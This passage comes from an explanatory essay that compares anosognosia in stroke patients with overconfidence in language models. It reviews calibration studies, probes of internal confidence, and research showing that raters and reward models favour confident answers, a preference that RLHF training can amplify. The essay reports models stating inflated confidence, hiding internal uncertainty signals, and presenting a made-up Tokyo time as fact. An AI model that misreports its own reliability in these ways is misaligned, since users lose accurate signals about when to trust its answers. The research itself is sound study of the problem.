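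Fotopoulou lists five things that could upset the balance. The patient can no longer test the arm by moving it. Signals from the arm, including emotional ones, may be weak or missing. Damage to regions involved in emotion and memory may stop him from learning from his errors, and a loss of the brain chemical dopamine may make those errors seem unimportant. Finally, he may have needed a lot of evidence to change his mind even before the stroke. Weinstein and Kahn were also interested in personality, but here the relevant trait is how firmly someone holds a belief about himself.

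She criticises earlier multi-cause accounts for simply adding one deficit to another. In her account, the causes interact, so a weak signal does more harm in someone who was already slow to change his mind. She calls the account a speculative sketch that still needs proper modelling and testing.

Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013), in *The riddle of anosognosia*, tested belief updating with a task unrelated to paralysis. Participants received a series of clues to a hidden word, each more informative than the last. After every clue, they guessed the word and rated their confidence. Anosognosic patients were overconfident even when the clues were too vague to support an answer. They often stuck to a wrong guess after a new clue had ruled it out, though all of them found the right word after the last clue, which made the answer obvious.

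The riddle results are good evidence that anosognosic patients have some difficulty updating beliefs even when the subject is not painful, since nobody needs protection from the answer to a word puzzle. This difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because an arm's failure to move when the patient tries to lift it seems to be evidence as clear as the last clue, yet many patients do not accept it. Vocat and colleagues think that the difficulty causes anosognosia when the patient has also lost movement, position sense or attention, which would make the evidence about the arm weaker than it looks to the examiner. A supporter of the defence account could say instead that the patients solved the riddles because the answers were not painful.

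### Anosognosia as a delusion

Davies, Davies and Coltheart (2005), in *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions*, start by observing that a patient's belief that a paralysed arm works meets the usual definition of a delusion. Two-factor theorists think a delusion needs two separate causes. One produces the strange idea, and the other keeps the person from rejecting it.

In Capgras syndrome, patients believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. A common explanation is that a familiar face no longer feels familiar to the patient. But even without that feeling, most people would dismiss the idea of an impostor as absurd, so the patient must also have lost some of the ability to reject such ideas.

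In anosognosia, the first cause could be impaired feedback from the paralysed side, so the arm does not feel paralysed or may even seem to move. Some cognitive impairment would then keep the patient from correcting the mistake. Levine's discovery theory has a similar structure, but two-factor theorists apply this structure to delusions of every kind.

A motive could enter at either stage, as Ryan McKay, Robyn Langdon and Max Coltheart have argued for delusions in general. A wish to be well might give the patient the idea that his arm is fine, or make him less critical of that idea once he has it. In *Cognitive and Motivational Factors in Anosognosia*, Aimola Davies, Davies and colleagues also consider both cognitive and motivational causes. Marcel and colleagues' stroke study offers tentative evidence that motives affect how patients judge themselves. More men than women overestimated their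 driving ability, perhaps because driving mattered more to men socially. But the men may already have been more confident drivers before the stroke, and it is unclear whether the difference was any greater in anosognosic patients.

### An illustration with numbers

A made-up example shows how brain damage and a motive can lead to the same denial. Suppose a man with a newly paralysed arm starts out thinking the odds are 99 to 1 that it works. He tries to move it and fails, which is ten times as likely if the arm is paralysed as if it works, since a healthy arm may also fail to move when it is numb or caught in the bedclothes.

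Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence, each such failure should divide the odds that the arm works by ten. The odds fall to 9.9 to 1 after one failure and to 0.99 to 1 after two, when he should think the arm is about as likely to be paralysed as not.

Now suppose the stroke has cut the weight of this evidence to a tenth, so ten failures change his mind only as much as one would have before. Each failure now favours paralysis by only about 1.26 to 1, and he needs about twenty to reach even odds. He therefore takes far longer to recognise his paralysis, even though he has no wish to avoid the truth.

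A mixed account can add motive as a higher threshold for accepting bad news. Suppose a man with no motive to deny his paralysis accepts it as soon as it seems more likely than not, while a man who dreads it accepts it only when the odds reach 99 to 1. The table shows how many failed movements each man would need before accepting it.

| | No motive (accepts at even odds) | Strong motive (accepts at 99 to 1) |
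|---|---|---|
| Evidence has full weight | 2 | 4 |
| Evidence has a tenth of its weight | 20 | 40 |

Two hypothetical men have each tried and failed three times to move an arm. The first dreads paralysis but gives the evidence its full weight. He puts the odds that the arm is paralysed at 10 to 1, but won't accept it until they reach 99 to 1. The second has no motive for denial, but brain damage has weakened the evidence, so he still thinks the odds are about 50 to 1 that the arm works. Both tell the doctor that the arm is fine.

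Suppose the doctor now makes paralysis less frightening, perhaps by assuring both men that they will be able to live at home and keep their jobs, but tells them nothing new about the arm. If this lowers the frightened man's threshold to even odds, he will admit the paralysis at once, because he already has enough evidence. The man with brain damage will still deny it, because his denial wasn't caused by fear.

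The test is harder to interpret if a patient has both problems. After ten failures he would still think that the arm probably works, so reassurance would change nothing. After thirty he would put the odds that it is paralysed at about 10 to 1, and reassurance would get him to admit it. A researcher who offered reassurance too early might wrongly conclude that the patient had no motive.

In this example, a motive alone can't easily sustain a long denial. If the frightened man gave each failure full weight, he would still deny the paralysis after twenty failures only if he demanded odds of more than a billion billion to one before accepting it. This unrealistically assumes that each failure is independent evidence. If he blames arthritis, that one excuse covers every failure, and dread may make him quicker to accept it. The motive would then reduce the weight of the evidence, much as brain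 damage does, and reassurance might affect only how he interprets later failures.

### Can a mixed account turn out to be wrong?

A theory that allows several causes can explain almost any patient after the fact. Caronna praises Vuilleumier's account for covering patients who are unaware of their paralysis despite having no neglect and only a slight loss of position sense. Caronna writes that the main problem in these patients must lie in Belief or Check. But if doctors infer a fault in Belief or Check only because they have found nothing wrong with Appreciation, no patient could count as evidence against the account.

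Fotopoulou's account has the same weakness. Her five causes can combine differently in each patient, and she treats no particular loss of sensation or attention as necessary. So if a patient has perfect sensation but still denies the paralysis, one of the other causes can explain it. The two-factor account has been vague about its second, more important factor. Coltheart and Davies acknowledge in *Failure of hypothesis evaluation as a factor in delusional belief* that theorists had described this factor only in very general terms, as a failure to evaluate hypotheses. They have since tried to say in detail what that evaluation involves.

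Mixed accounts can still yield risky predictions if researchers commit to those predictions in advance. Fotopoulou and her colleagues did this in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, a study of 11 anosognosic and 15 aware patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Each patient rated from 0 to 10 how well they could do a two-handed task, such as putting on gloves or buttoning a shirt. They then tried it for up to a minute, rated how well they had done, and rated again how well they would be able to do it.

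Each patient did this once with an object on his right and once with a different object on his left, with a break in between. The researchers varied which side came first. They expected neglect to reduce the weight of evidence from the left, and predicted that anosognosic patients would be worse at noticing their failures there and at learning from them.

The first prediction failed, since most anosognosic patients recognised their poor performance about equally well on both sides. The results did support the second prediction. Only three patients raised their estimates again after failing on the right, whereas after failing on the left, only three stuck to what they had just observed and most of the others went back towards their original optimism. One patient said he knew he could put on gloves and just couldn't do it now, adding, "If we were at home, this would be no problem".

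The difference between the sides is hard for a defence account to explain, because failing to put on a pair of gloves is equally unwelcome on the left and on the right. But the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), with about ten patients and a single attempt on each side.

The researchers also tried to predict each patient's final rating from the two earlier ones. One formula gave the failed attempt less weight the worse the patient's neglect was on a test of attention. For a patient who rated himself 8 beforehand and 2 after failing, a weight of one half would predict a final rating of 5. Another formula set the weight by how confident the patient said he was in each rating. On the left, the formula based on neglect predicted patients' final ratings better than the one based on confidence.

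When a prediction of Fotopoulou's account failed, the researchers were able to keep the account by proposing that neglect affects how patients use an error rather than whether they notice it. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but it needs a new test because they reached it afterwards. The experiment also varied attention but not emotion. Its success therefore supports the claim that patients give too little weight to evidence about their left side, but it doesn't show whether they also have a motive for denial.

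Brain scans do not settle which account is right either. Pacella and colleagues linked unawareness to damage in three separate systems, which counts against explanations with a single cause but is consistent with any account that has several. A better test of the two-factor account would measure the second factor separately, perhaps with riddles like those of Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier. If the account is right, patients who have lost feedback from the arm but revise their answers to the riddles normally should know that they are paralysed. If many of them do not, that would count against the account.

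The emotion-regulation account makes the riskiest prediction about motives, which is that patients should become more aware when the paralysis becomes easier to bear. *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness* says that changing how patients see the emotional consequences of their paralysis can have dramatic effects on awareness. This is close to the test in the illustration, but that test also requires leaving the patient's information about the arm unchanged. Giving him a less upsetting explanation for the paralysis would not qualify, because it might also make paralysis seem more likely.

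### Where recent reviews stand

In their 2025 review, Langer and Bogousslavsky conclude that each theory explains only some of the findings, and that several mechanisms probably work together in most patients. They suggest that a strict division between organic and psychological causes may be artificial. The common element they find is difficulty in updating beliefs, and they quote a 1925 suggestion by the physician Barkman that patients without sensation on the left fall back on their memory of being well. They also ask what makes it so hard for a patient to reject a mistaken idea, which the two-factor account leaves open.

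Gainotti (2026) favors the motivational approach, particularly the idea that the stroke damages a system for regulating emotion. Part of his evidence is a patient who became aware of his paralysis through video feedback. The patient was so distressed that after several sessions he tried to avoid more. His distress shows that awareness can be very painful, but it doesn't show that the pain had kept him unaware.

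Gainotti also discusses a review by Kim and colleagues, in which treatments that let patients compare what they meant to do with what happened, or watch themselves from outside, had more lasting effects than treatments aimed at neglect. This fits the view that patients need more or better evidence. But Gainotti points out that patients do not improve steadily, and may give inconsistent answers or slip back.

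Such relapses are a problem for the simplest version of the weak-evidence account. In the numerical illustration, each failure moves the man a little closer to accepting the paralysis, and nothing moves him back. A patient who relapses must have forgotten the evidence, lost access to it, dismissed it as a one-off, or suppressed it. Besharati's patient ED, who relapsed although she remembered the video, may have been suppressing the knowledge. She may equally have been like the patient with the gloves, who accepted that he had failed and still expected to manage at home.

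## How much do language models know about their own reliability?

If language models overclaim because of a defect in self-knowledge, a model's stated confidence should be no higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Its output probabilities and internal activity should not distinguish right answers from wrong ones either. A clear internal signal of the difference would count against this explanation, at least for that model and that kind of task.

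A well-calibrated model may still be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so researchers also use a score called AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A model's stated confidence may score poorly for several reasons. The model may have no information about which of its answers are right, as the self-knowledge defect requires. It may have the information but not use it when stating its confidence. Or it may have the information for some kinds of task and not others, in which case a result about trivia is weak evidence about programming.

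### Before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models, most of which had only been pretrained. The largest was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. It could also answer a question in its own words and then judge whether the answer was true. The answers it rated as probably true were right far more often than its answers overall.

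They also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly, and sampled 30 answers per question to measure how often the models were right. On trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. The figure rose to 78% when they placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall before the question.

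Some of this self-knowledge may be knowledge of which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, trained on different text, on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46 to 48% on the questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only the other got right. The predictions therefore reflected the particular model a little, but probably reflected the difficulty of the questions much more. Even so, a model that can recognise hard questions has usable information about when it is likely to be wrong.

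OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, which includes RLHF. Before post-training, the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. Afterwards they matched much less closely, although the two versions did equally well on average in multiple-choice exams.

A model that was well calibrated before post-training must have had some means of judging its answers, so its later overconfidence looks more like a product of training than an original incapacity. But post-training could have destroyed the information about which answers are right, rather than made the model stop using it. Kadavath and colleagues found evidence against this in their own RLHF models, where flattening all the probabilities by the same factor largely restored calibration. A uniform correction can't add that information,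 so it must have survived post-training.

Later work has broadly confirmed the pattern. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests, pretrained models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even the small ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

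Nakkiran and colleagues explain the good calibration as a by-product of pretraining. If a model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time, lowering that probability would make it better at predicting text, and pretraining tends to find such easy improvements. Training on preferences doesn't reward calibration in this way, and may reward overconfidence if raters and reward models favour confident answers. In one family of models, further training on example answers did little harm to calibration, while training on preferences between answers did a lot.

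The GPT-4 comparison, however, used answer probabilities, not the model's stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both in six pairs of models. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the six pairs, in percentage points.

| Measure of confidence | Before post-training | After post-training, in chat format |
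|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer option | 6 | 22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an option is correct | 10 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 61 |

Post-training made every measure worse, but the percentages the models stated were already poor before it, when their probabilities were fairly accurate. A reward for sounding sure cannot have caused that earlier gap between stated percentages and probabilities. Nothing in pretraining requires a model to turn its own probabilities into a percentage.

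Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also presented identical answers either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion. Models' stated confidence averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be their own, and GPT-5.2's was 11 points higher. In this respect, the models resemble the patients who judged the examiner's abilities more realistically than their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it, which would inflate its confidence even without a motive to protect itself.

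### Six models guess the authors' ages

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on a task where the obvious clue is misleading. Three students had answered "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand in a community-college biology exam. The most formal answer came from a 17-year-old who was content with life but unsure if he was happy. A 28-year-old woman wrote about having a home and a full belly, and a 45-year-old man wanted season tickets for ice hockey.

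In most of the 1,075 usable sessions, the models had to match the three texts to the three authors and give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. The table shows accuracy and average confidence when the models received no background information. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The last column gives the correlation between confidence and correctness across four versions of the matching task.

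| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Only Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, and the link was weak. Sol and DeepSeek showed no detectable link between confidence and correctness, and the other three models were more confident when they were wrong. Sol's average confidence almost equalled its accuracy, but this did not help identify its mistakes.

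After most matching sessions, Lee revealed the right answers and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek's explanations mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions, far more often than any other model's, although DeepSeek was the least accurate and most confident of the six models. A model's fluent explanation of a mistake is therefore poor evidence that it could have detected the mistake.

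These results do not show how well the models judge themselves in general. Lee chose texts that contradict the usual link between formal writing and age, so any judge who relied on style would be confidently wrong. People might do no better, but Lee did not test any. Each model made hundreds of matches, but all with the same three texts, so a correlation may reflect little more than which text misled that model most. DeepSeek's confidence hardly varied, which made any correlation hard to detect.

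Lee calls the work a case study and does not use it to estimate how often such errors occur. The study shows that stated confidence can fail completely, even in recent models, when a familiar clue is misleading. Lee did not measure the models' internal confidence, so the study cannot show whether they lacked a better signal of their reliability or had one and failed to report it.

### Predicting success at a task

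Predicting whether one will succeed at a task is different from judging a finished answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed signs of improvement.

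Barkan and colleagues then gave ten models 499 multi-step software repairs and asked for a new estimate after every step. They expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem, but only four models were significantly better at separating successes from failures at the end than at the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence kept rising slowly on tasks they went on to fail.

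*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 harder code repairs. A separate copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. After seeing the finished repairs, GPT-5.2 Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the repairs succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when 22% succeeded, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when 27% succeeded.

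The AUROC of these estimates was only 0.51 to 0.58. It rose to 0.53 to 0.64 when the copy saw the problem without the repair. The difference was too small to be reliable with 100 tasks, but it appeared in all three models, perhaps because a plausible repair distracts from how hard the problem was. Gemini rated GPT's repairs higher than its own and was overconfident about both, so favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence.

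The models sometimes became less confident without getting better at telling good repairs from bad ones. During the repairs, Claude's estimates fell in 97% of cases and GPT's in 71%, by similar amounts whether or not the repair worked. Asking the copy to look for bugs also lowered the estimates. GPT's fell equally for good and bad repairs, while Gemini's and Claude's fell more for bad ones. If that difference holds up in a larger test, Gemini and Claude could find relevant evidence but did not look for it unless asked.

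In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models could accept or decline simulated contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Their choices roughly fitted the chances of success they had stated. The inflated estimates therefore seem to have guided what the models did as well as what they said, which is a reason not to assume that they had accurate estimates and exaggerated them when asked. A more accurate signal may still exist inside a model without affecting its choices or its stated estimates.

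Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, looked for a signal that predicts success in a small model working through household tasks, text adventures and simulated shopping. Before special training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of its probabilities over possible next words predicted success better in all three settings. The model therefore had at least some information about its chances of success that its stated confidence did not reflect.

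Hathidara then trained the model on recorded attempts, rewarding confidence that matched the attempt's outcome. Its AUROC rose to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of the gain came from the length of the attempt, since a formula using only the step number and the length of the output did at least as well in two of the three settings. With those two clues removed, the trained model scored 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained model was close to chance.

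In a further experiment, the model learned from its own attempts. It mainly learned to recognise at the first step which tasks it would fail, and found it harder to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Both kinds of training gave the model feedback about success and failure, so it may have learned new facts about difficulty as well as how to report information it already had.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

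Researchers look for unreported information more directly by training a probe, a simple program that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right. They can also use the model's output probabilities, as in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026). For one model in that study, average stated confidence stayed between 87 and 90% however badly the researchers degraded the images. In very poor light, its stated confidence was 87%, but only 22% of its answers were right. Its output probabilities still separated right answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99, based on about 100 images per condition.

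Text models can show a similar pattern. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence performed near chance, and calls this a "readout failure". In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts that a model stated with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time. A probe's average calibration error was 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the stated probabilities.

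The forecasting comparison is weaker evidence than the image study that a model has information it doesn't report. Researchers fit a probe to known outcomes, which helps its calibration, and they could have improved the model's stated numbers by rescaling them against known outcomes too. In the image study, the model's stated confidence stayed near 87%, and rescaling a nearly constant number cannot show which answers are wrong.

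*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason why information about a model's accuracy does not reach its stated confidence. Probes could predict both accuracy and stated confidence from a model's internal activity, but the two predictions relied on almost entirely unrelated patterns. The model had only been pretrained, so RLHF had not separated them. The case resembles Geschwind's police officer, who could recognise objects with his left hand but misnamed them aloud. In both cases, the failure to report the information can be explained without a motive.

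A model's stated confidence may also reflect its decision to give an answer rather than the chance that the answer is right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Kumaran that stated confidence predicts whether a model will answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer will be correct.

A successful probe does not prove that the model itself could use the information it detects. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes could detect when a model's reasoning relied on a corrupted step, even when its stated confidence did not reflect this. But the paper warns that reading a model's state is different from predicting its behaviour. The same caution applies to implicit awareness in patients. There is some reason for optimism about models, because rewarding calibration during training seems to improve how they translate an existing internal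 signal into stated confidence (*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, 2026).

### Where the information exists and where it may not

Models' internal signals about whether their answers are right are sometimes weak. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe of one model separated right from wrong multiple-choice answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, and corrected output probabilities did about as well, at 0.62. The model therefore had little internal information about its mistakes that it could have reported.

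The timing of the measurement also matters. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes were better calibrated after a model had worked out its answer than before. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activity early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions once their difficulty was taken into account. The activity could still help to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

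Kadavath and colleagues had already found that self-prediction carries over unevenly between tasks. A model trained only on trivia to predict its own success also predicted it very well on arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.93. Its AUROC was 0.69 for writing Python functions and 0.61 for supplying the last word of a passage. Training on those tasks as well raised these scores to 0.88 and 0.85. The model could therefore learn to predict its success on them, although the extra training may have supplied some of the information it had lacked.

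On factual questions, the evidence mostly suggests that models contain information about their own reliability but under-report it, so a complete lack of self-knowledge is unlikely. The signal ranges from slight to strong. Telling a model that mistakes will be penalized may not be enough to bring this information out, since Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found in *Honesty over Accuracy* that frontier models rarely abstain even when warned of heavy penalties. On short programming tasks, the model's stated estimate reflects some of the information but is too high.

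Long tasks are harder to classify. Leading models' stated estimates are close to chance on difficult repairs, but the internal evidence comes from Hathidara's much smaller model doing simpler work. The model may lack some of the necessary information, because whether a repair works can depend on tests it has not run. Missing information of this kind would not explain why a model claims to have read a file it never opened.

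## Do human raters and reward models favour confident answers?

RLHF can explain overclaiming only if human raters tend to choose confident answers over equally good hedged ones, and the reward model learns that tendency from their choices. Training on the reward model's scores must then make the language model sound more confident than its accuracy warrants.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that training favours confident answers. In one example, a commercial model gave the exact time in Tokyo, then conceded when the user questioned it that it had no access to real-time data. DeVilling regards this as indifference to truth rather than deception, and attributes it to training systems to satisfy their users. The essay asserts that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty but does not test this claim.

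### What raters reward

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to write authoritatively or cautiously, as if they did not know the topic. One group of paid online workers rated the quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 themselves.

The workers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, and missed more of them in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions, though the researchers had found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. This is good evidence that people who do not check carefully miss more errors when the wording is confident.

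It is less clear that raters like confidence for its own sake. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive. The instructions also changed both what the models wrote and how they wrote it.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a preference for confident answers in four sets of annotators' comparisons that developers had used to train a reward model. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators picked hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones, but they also picked plain answers 9% more often than answers with phrases such as "I'm certain". So these annotators had a small bias against doubt and no bias towards extra certainty. The bias against doubt may partly reflect differences in answer quality, because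 Zhou and colleagues did not compare hedged and plain versions of the same answer.

A bias against doubt may be enough to produce overclaiming, even if a model never says it is sure, because people treat a plain statement as a confident one. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions and only the opening words of an AI's answer. The participants relied on the AI about 90% of the time when the answer began plainly, and about as often when it began with a claim of certainty. When it began with a phrase of doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

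Raters also dislike getting no answer. Hosking and colleagues compared ten kinds of fault and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva et al. found that users of LMArena, where people vote between models' answers, also tend to vote against refusals. Many of those refusals concerned harmful requests, so the votes are weak evidence of how the same people would treat an honest "I don't know". Movva et al. also found that preferences differ widely between datasets, so a bias in one group of raters may not appear in another.

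How developers ask for judgements may also matter. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that asking raters to choose between two answers favours the more assertive one. It recommends collecting separate ratings as well because they preserve more detail.

### What reward models learn

The evidence of bias is much stronger for reward models than for raters. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model trained on comparisons like those they had analysed. On questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain responses, 0.82 for responses with phrases of certainty, and −1.86 for responses with phrases of doubt. The annotators had also favoured certainty over doubt, but only slightly, so the model's gap between plain and hedged responses is surprisingly large. One reason may be that hedging had less effect on people's choices because the answers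 they compared also differed in many other ways. Another is that the reward model may have learned to associate hedging with bad answers.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to identical answers. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even when people had rejected the answer.

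Newer reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When they hedged only the right answer, the reward models picked it an average of 22.6 percentage points less often. On school maths problems, the leading model scored the hedged right answer above the unhedged wrong one in only 26.5% of pairs.

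A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it comes with a warning. The leading model did so in at most 10% of pairs in any subject. Of the five models, only one, from the Allen Institute for AI, was a clear exception. It scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher in 62.6% of pairs on one set of general-knowledge questions, but showed the usual bias towards confident answers on the other three sets.

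Fein and colleagues also retested the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used. Hedging lowered its accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 22.6 to 30.6 points for the four newer models. The older model had less accuracy to lose, since it was no better than chance on the maths problems even without hedges. Still, the newer models remain biased against answers that express doubt.

The bias also hides information that the reward models have about whether their rankings are right. On exam questions that the leading model ranked correctly, it scored a plain right answer above its hedged version 99.7% of the time. On questions it ranked wrongly, where doubt would have been appropriate, the figure was 98.6%. Fein and colleagues then found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged from plain answers and subtracted it. The figures fell to 65% and 34%, so the model now tended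 to reward confidence where its ranking was right and doubt where it was wrong. The correction barely changed the reward models' scores on a general benchmark.

### An illustration of how a small preference grows

Training can turn a mild preference into a nearly universal habit, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a language model can give an answer in two equally good versions, one confident and one hedged, and at first gives each half the time. Raters choose the confident version 60% of the time, so the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1.

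Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that the odds of raters choosing one answer over another equal *e* raised to the difference between the answers' rewards. To match odds of 1.5 in favour of the confident version, its reward must be higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41.

Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. Formally, training maximises

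average reward − β × departure from the starting model.

The departure is a quantity called the KL divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities have not changed and grows as they move away from their old values. The penalty weight, β, sets how much each unit of departure costs. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the standard solution: multiply each answer's original probability by *e* to the power of its reward divided by β, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For two versions of an answer, this means

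new odds = old odds × *e*^(reward gap / β).

With old odds of 1 to 1, a reward gap of 0.41 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the new odds are *e*^4.05 (1.5 to the tenth power), or about 58 to 1. The model now gives the confident version about 98% of the time.

The table shows the share of confident versions after training for other preferences and penalty weights, always starting from even odds.

| Raters choose the confident version | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
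|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 88% | 98% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model exactly reproduces the raters' split. With a lower weight, it favours confident wording more strongly than the raters did, because training maximises the reward instead of matching the raters' proportions. Even a 55% preference, closer to the small bias that Zhou and colleagues found, can produce confident wording most of the time.

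The formula simplifies real training by assuming that the reward model captures raters' preferences perfectly and that training reaches the best possible result. Developers also use different penalty weights and reward scales, so 98% is not a prediction about any actual model.

If the raters in this example prefer confidence equally for right and wrong answers, the model will state 98% of each confidently, and users will learn almost nothing from its tone about whether an answer is right. If raters could instead spot errors, and preferred the confident version of right answers and the hedged version of wrong ones, each 60% of the time, a model that could also tell its right answers from its wrong ones would learn to hedge on about 98% of its errors.

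But a model without that self-knowledge would have to word its right and wrong answers the same way. If 70% of its answers were right, confident answers would receive 0.16 more reward on average, and the model would state about 84% of its answers confidently, including the same share of its errors. Better raters can therefore correct a trained tendency to sound confident but cannot make up for a lack of self-knowledge.

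### What happens to the language model

Comparisons of models before and after RLHF fit this account. Zhou and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 and a version trained on example answers both used more phrases of doubt than of certainty when asked to express their confidence. The version trained with RLHF used more phrases of certainty. Nakkiran and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that more recent models were more overconfident after post-training than before. But post-training changes many things at once, so these comparisons cannot show that the reward model was responsible.

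Leng and colleagues ran a better test by changing only the reward model between training runs. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and in a quarter of the simpler prompts they asked it to state its confidence. They trained one version with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model they had retrained to favour high confidence on answers people had chosen and low confidence on answers people had rejected.

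They also tried a method that needed no new reward model. It removed the stated confidence from the answer before scoring it, then compared the score with a running average. High confidence earned a bonus if the answer scored above that average and a penalty if it scored below.

The table averages their results over six sets of questions that the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

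| Training | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 43 | 0.55 |
| RLHF without requests for confidence | 41 | 0.55 |
| RLHF with requests, ordinary reward model | 46 | 0.51 |
| RLHF with requests, retrained reward model | 37 | 0.56 |
| RLHF with requests, bonus or penalty for confidence | 33 | 0.54 |

When the training prompts asked the language model to state its confidence, training with the ordinary reward model made that confidence worse, to the point that it was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was close to 0.5, the value for random guessing. Retraining the reward model reduced the calibration error on all six sets. This is direct evidence that a reward model's bias can cause overconfidence, at least in a small model.

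The table also shows that this explanation is incomplete, because the model was already badly overconfident before RLHF and correcting the reward removed only part of the problem. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but for Llama 3 it reduced calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons.

Some of that improvement came from more accurate answers rather than lower confidence. When Llama 3 worked through school maths problems step by step, RLHF raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and cut its calibration error from 44 points to 26. The error fell by almost as much as accuracy rose, which suggests that the model remained nearly certain of every answer but was right more often.

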